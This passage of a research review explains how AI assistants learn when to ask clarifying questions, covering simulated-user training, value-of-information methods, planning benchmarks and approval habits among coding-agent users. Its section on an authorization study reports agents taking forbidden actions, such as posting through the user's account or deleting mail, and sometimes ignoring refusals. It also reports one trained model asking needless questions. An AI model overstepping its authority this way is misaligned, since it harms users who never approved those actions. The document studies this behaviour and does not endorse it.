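4. A clarifying question scores the share of users whose final answer is the one they wanted. The direct answer scores the share of users for whom it is right.
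5. In each pair of responses, the higher score wins, and the model trains on these pairs with DPO. If a clarifying question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

Suppose ten people ask what to pack for Georgia, and six of them mean the American state. A packing list for the state is right for six people, but asking which Georgia they mean can lead to the right list for all ten, so the question scores higher. If all ten meant the state, the scores would be equal, and the list would be preferred. Asking carries no penalty apart from this tie rule, so a question that helped only one user in a hundred would still score higher than a direct answer.

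The table shows how well the final answers matched the ones users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the middle three rows, the model always asks a question first.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, after imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, after further training on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
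| Asks, after further training on what followed | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, after training on what followed | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ratings of single replies clearly improved the questions only for Llama 2, while scores based on what followed improved them for all three models.

In the last row, the Llama 2 version answered 44% of the questions directly and scored 24.3, only slightly above the 23.4 it would have scored by picking that 44% at random. The method was therefore much better at teaching models what to ask than when to ask.

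Asking also helped with questions that had only one meaning, where Llama 2 improved from 25.4 to 38.3. This calls for some caution, because the simulated user knows the right answer when it writes its reply. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can still hint at it. A real person who asks a factual question usually can't give such hints.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

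Many jobs need more than one question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward each response for its effect on the rest of the conversation:

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\,[\,R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\,]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ is the response, $g$ is the user's goal and $f$ is a possible continuation. To estimate the average, the system simulates a few more turns with GPT-4o-mini as the user. The score $R^*$ has three parts: how well the final document, program or solution meets the goal; a penalty for long conversations; and another language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

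In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The original model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, immediately wrote a complete program that also removed common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model first asked about such choices. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the complete but wrong program. When the system simulated two or three further turns, the question scored much higher.

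After training, the model solved 16.5% of hard mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for the original model when instructed to be proactive. On programming tasks, the figures were 13.0% and 11.0%. Conversations also became shorter. But the model learned to ask unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The reward for engagement may have contributed, since it can favour questions whose answers make no difference.

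Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original one, and people spent 10.4% less time. People took longest with the assistant that was only instructed to be proactive, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same questions. These results are good evidence that training on simulated users can carry over to real people, but the study covered only writing tasks. Participants also had to continue for at least eight turns, which suits an assistant that prolongs the conversation, and someone who wanted a quick draft might have been less patient.

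### Telling the assistant how unwelcome a question is

How welcome a question is depends on the situation. A driver using a voice assistant may prefer a short question to a long answer that covers every possibility, while someone at a desk may prefer the long answer. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a single model to adjust to such differences. The prompt states two penalties, and the model learns to maximise

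$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha\, n_{\text{questions}} - \beta\, n_{\text{words}}$$

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and $n_{\text{words}}$ is the length of the final answer. The assistant can guess, ask, or answer for several meanings at once.

Suppose asking a question would raise the expected accuracy by 10 points, and so would making the answer 30 words longer. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.7$, asking gains a net 8 points and the longer answer loses 11, so the assistant should ask. With $\alpha = 20$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the longer answer gains 7 and asking loses 10. With $\alpha = 20$ and $\beta = 0.7$, both lose points, so the assistant should guess.

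In training, copies of Gemma 2 9B played both the user and the assistant. For each request and pair of penalties, the researchers simulated many conversations and found which sequence of moves (such as asking and then answering) had the highest average reward across the request's possible meanings. They then trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed this sequence. Averaging first matters because a guess sometimes gets a high reward by luck.

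On ambiguous factual questions, the model asked for clarification 67% of the time before training and 40% afterwards, and its answers became more accurate. Before training, it asked more often, rather than less, when the prompt set a higher penalty for questions. After training, it asked less as the penalty rose, even for penalties not used in training.

Its questions also improved. In a test about financial tables, a user wanted to know in which year "transition costs and project assets" were below 100 million, and the table listed them under two categories. The trained model asked which category the user meant, while the untrained one asked what the user meant by "less than 100 million", learned nothing and gave the wrong year.

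Berant and colleagues do not explain how an assistant would find out a user's penalties. Their reward also penalizes all mistakes equally, so a wrong answer to a quiz question loses as much as a wrong answer about medicine.

### Calculating whether to ask

The method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, called REVOIR, needs no training. Before each reply, it makes a language model estimate how much the answer to a question would be worth:

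1. The model lists several hypotheses about what the user wants (five, in the question-answering tests). It weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far. These weights are the assistant's belief.
2. It drafts one or more possible actions, such as answers or plans, and estimates how good each would be under every hypothesis. The best weighted average, minus any cost to the user, is the value of acting now.
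3. It drafts several questions. For each one, it picks a hypothesis according to the weights and simulates how a user with that intent would reply.
4. It updates the weights as if the reply were real and works out the value of the best action under the new belief.
5. It averages this value over the simulated replies and subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the answer. The result is the value of asking.

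The assistant asks if and only if

$$V_{\text{ask}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_{\text{act}}(b')\bigr] - C_{\text{question}} - C_{\text{answer}} \;>\; V_{\text{act}}(b)$$

where $b$ is the belief now and $b'$ is the belief after the reply. After a real answer, the calculation starts again. The language model makes all the estimates, so the result is only as good as its guesses about the user.

#### When users can correct mistakes

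If the user can respond to a wrong answer, acting also provides information. In that case, REVOIR increases $V_{\text{act}}$ by the value of a second attempt after a simulated correction, minus a penalty for making that correction.

In the Georgia example, the right packing list is worth 10 points and asking first is worth 9. A single guess is right 60% of the time, so it is worth 6. If the user can correct a wrong guess by replying "I meant the country", and doing so subtracts 2 points for their trouble, guessing first is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (10 - 2) = 9.2$, so the assistant should guess. It should ask only if a correction subtracts more than 2.5 points.

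The email assistant should still ask which Alex the user means. Sending the confidential contract to the wrong person loses 20 points that no correction can recover. Even if the user could correct the mistake without trouble, sending first would be worth only $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20 + 10) = 2$, compared with 9 for asking.

#### Results

In one test, a household assistant had to prepare meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, about 6 percentage points more than an assistant that always asked. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR's prompt included examples of other users' preferences, and without them it satisfied 50 to 52%.

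On ambiguous factual questions, a version that maximised information gain was about as accurate as REVOIR but asked more questions. This fits the earlier coffee robot example, where the most informative question had no effect on the route. When users could correct the answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions, as it should. In tests with a small Llama model, it was the only method whose total number of questions and corrections fell once corrections were possible.

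Ordinary reasoning models did not make this calculation on their own. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification, and its answers did not improve consistently. Other models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether the user should clarify the request.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and it depends on the hypotheses it is given. If all the hypotheses concern the American state, the calculation will give no reason to ask which Georgia the user means.

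### Finding the facts that matter

The Ask2Decide test measures whether agents ask about the right things. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 planning tasks, such as assigning drivers and scheduling nurses. The agent gets a request and some records, but an operator knows facts that the records lack, such as that a van has to return early or a nurse's certificate has lapsed.

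Because these are optimisation problems, a solver can calculate how much each fact matters. Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss of plan $x$, which is 0 for the best plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. The importance of a hidden fact is

$$\Delta = \min_x \max\{\ell_{\text{without}}(x),\; \ell_{\text{with}}(x)\}$$

where the two losses are those of the same plan if the fact is false and if it is true. The agent picks the plan whose worse case is best, and $\Delta$ is the loss that remains. If one plan is best in both cases, $\Delta$ is zero and the agent has no reason to ask.

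Facts that seem important can have a value of zero. In one task, a sweet factory can make a profit of $2,800 today, and the records contain outdated prices for two ingredients. The best possible profit would appear to be $3,250 with the old price of glucose syrup, or $5,110 with the old price of maltose. The correct maltose price changes the best recipe and has a $\Delta$ of 0.093, but the correct syrup price leaves the recipe unchanged, so its $\Delta$ is zero once the agent knows the other facts.

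The researchers paired many of the relevant facts with irrelevant ones of the same form. In a transport task, for example, the first vehicle has to return by 10:00 and the second by 10:40, but only the first deadline matters. An agent that asks sensible questions should learn the relevant facts much more often than the irrelevant ones.

| Agent | Relevant facts learned | Irrelevant facts learned | Questions per task | First plans impossible to carry out |
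|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 8.2 | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 5.9 | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 3.9 | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3% | 0% | 0.6 | 98% |

When the agents received every fact at the start, only 5 to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, so most of the failures came from missing information. Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On the 17 large tasks that the solver could fully optimise, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the irrelevant ones.

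In the test, operators answered only questions about a specific object, so the agent learned nothing by asking "is anything different today?", which a real dispatcher would probably answer. This rule helps explain why agents missed so many facts, but not why they learned irrelevant facts almost as often as relevant ones. Tang and colleagues suggest using the solver to rank possible questions. For example, an agent could try an earlier return time for each vehicle and ask only about the vehicles for which this changes the best plan. This would be an exact version of REVOIR's estimate.

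### Real users are less forthcoming

Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, and compared them with a language model given the same notes and a simple instruction to play the part. After a wrong plan, the people left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, and many just said that the plan was wrong. The language model left out the fact in only 7% of its replies.

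An assistant that learns from such simulated users may rely too much on being corrected. Suppose the traveller could mean any of three places, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A wrong packing list followed by a correction subtracts 2.2 points. If the user says only "that's wrong", the assistant still has to ask, which subtracts another point.

- If users leave out the fact 7% of the time, guessing first subtracts an average of $0.4 \times (2.2 + 0.07) = 0.91$ points. That is less than the 1 point for asking, so the assistant should guess.
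- If they leave it out 43% of the time, guessing first subtracts $0.4 \times (2.2 + 0.43) = 1.05$ points, so the assistant should ask.

This matters for REVOIR because the method uses one language model to simulate the user, and another played the user in its tests. The researchers deliberately used different user models and also tested a simulated inattentive user. But both language models could still tend to explain every mistake in full, and nobody has yet tested the method with real users.

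Training on simulated users can still work. The people in Wu and colleagues' study preferred the assistant that had learned from simulated users. In *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025), an agent that collected information from several colleagues got broadly similar results when a real person played one of them. The problems with simulated users may be limited to certain kinds of reply. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of programming agents from their recorded sessions, some participants said that their simulated selves kept insisting on points they would have dropped.

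Tang and colleagues also reduced the gap by building a second simulated operator that copies how often people accept, reject, hint or explain, and how long their replies are. It left out the correcting fact 48% of the time, close to the human rate, and on average its replies differed from human ones about half as much as the simple version's did. In a comparison with one planning agent, both simulated operators led to the same main conclusion about missing information. Copying average behaviour doesn't make a simulation accurate for a particular user. The participants were also reading from notes in a role that wasn't their own, and people may explain more or less when the plan is for their own work.

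### Asking before exceeding the user's authority

An assistant may understand a request and still do something the user never authorised. If a user asks which emails they could delete, the agent might start deleting them. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases of this kind and developed them into 286 test tasks. Each task specifies what the user asked for, what counts as finishing the job, and which actions would exceed the agent's authority. In one task, the agent may read a forum to find out why a program doesn't compile, but may not post there through the user's account.

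The test environment left the forbidden actions technically possible. The agent could consult a simulated user, who answered questions and refused any proposal that went too far, but never volunteered where the limits were. The researchers ran four models with two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of agent software, for 6,864 runs in total.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate varied from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and software, and reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that someone who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. That conclusion is too strong, because they built the tasks from cases where agents had already overstepped and added pressures that encourage it. Agents probably overstep less often in everyday tasks. However, the test counted only the forbidden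 actions listed for each task, so it may have missed others.

Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of the runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. Adjusted for the model, software, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of overstepping were about 40% lower when the agent had consulted the user. This correlation doesn't prove that asking prevented overstepping, because an agent that is more careful in a particular run may both ask more and overstep less. To test whether asking itself helps, researchers could make agents consult the user in a random half of the runs.

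The simulated user refused every forbidden action that an agent proposed, so in the runs counted in the 14.0%, the agent must have overstepped before it asked, asked about something else, or ignored the refusal. The study doesn't report how often each of these happened. Ignoring a refusal would be disobedience, but the other two are failures to ask the right question in time.

An agent that weighed the value of asking would be most careful where a mistake could do serious harm. The researchers tested this with 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of the runs with such harm and 20.8% of those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the four models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful when the action was harmful.

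### Approvals in everyday use

Usage data show that people grow tired of approving actions, or at least come to think it unnecessary. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that new users turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the program about 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic's interpretation is that people shift from checking every step in advance to intervening when something goes wrong.

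This is REVOIR's choice between questions and corrections, but here the user makes it. Automatic approval makes sense for most programming, where people can usually undo a bad edit. In separate data on agents that other companies built with its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Automatic approval is risky for those actions because an interruption comes too late. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would rarely disturb anyone, if it could recognise those actions.

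The number of actions between messages also limits how much people can check. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user message led to about ten actions on average. People made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Deleting a file or posting on a forum is often a decision about how to do something, so the actions most likely to need approval are often ones that people already leave to the agent.
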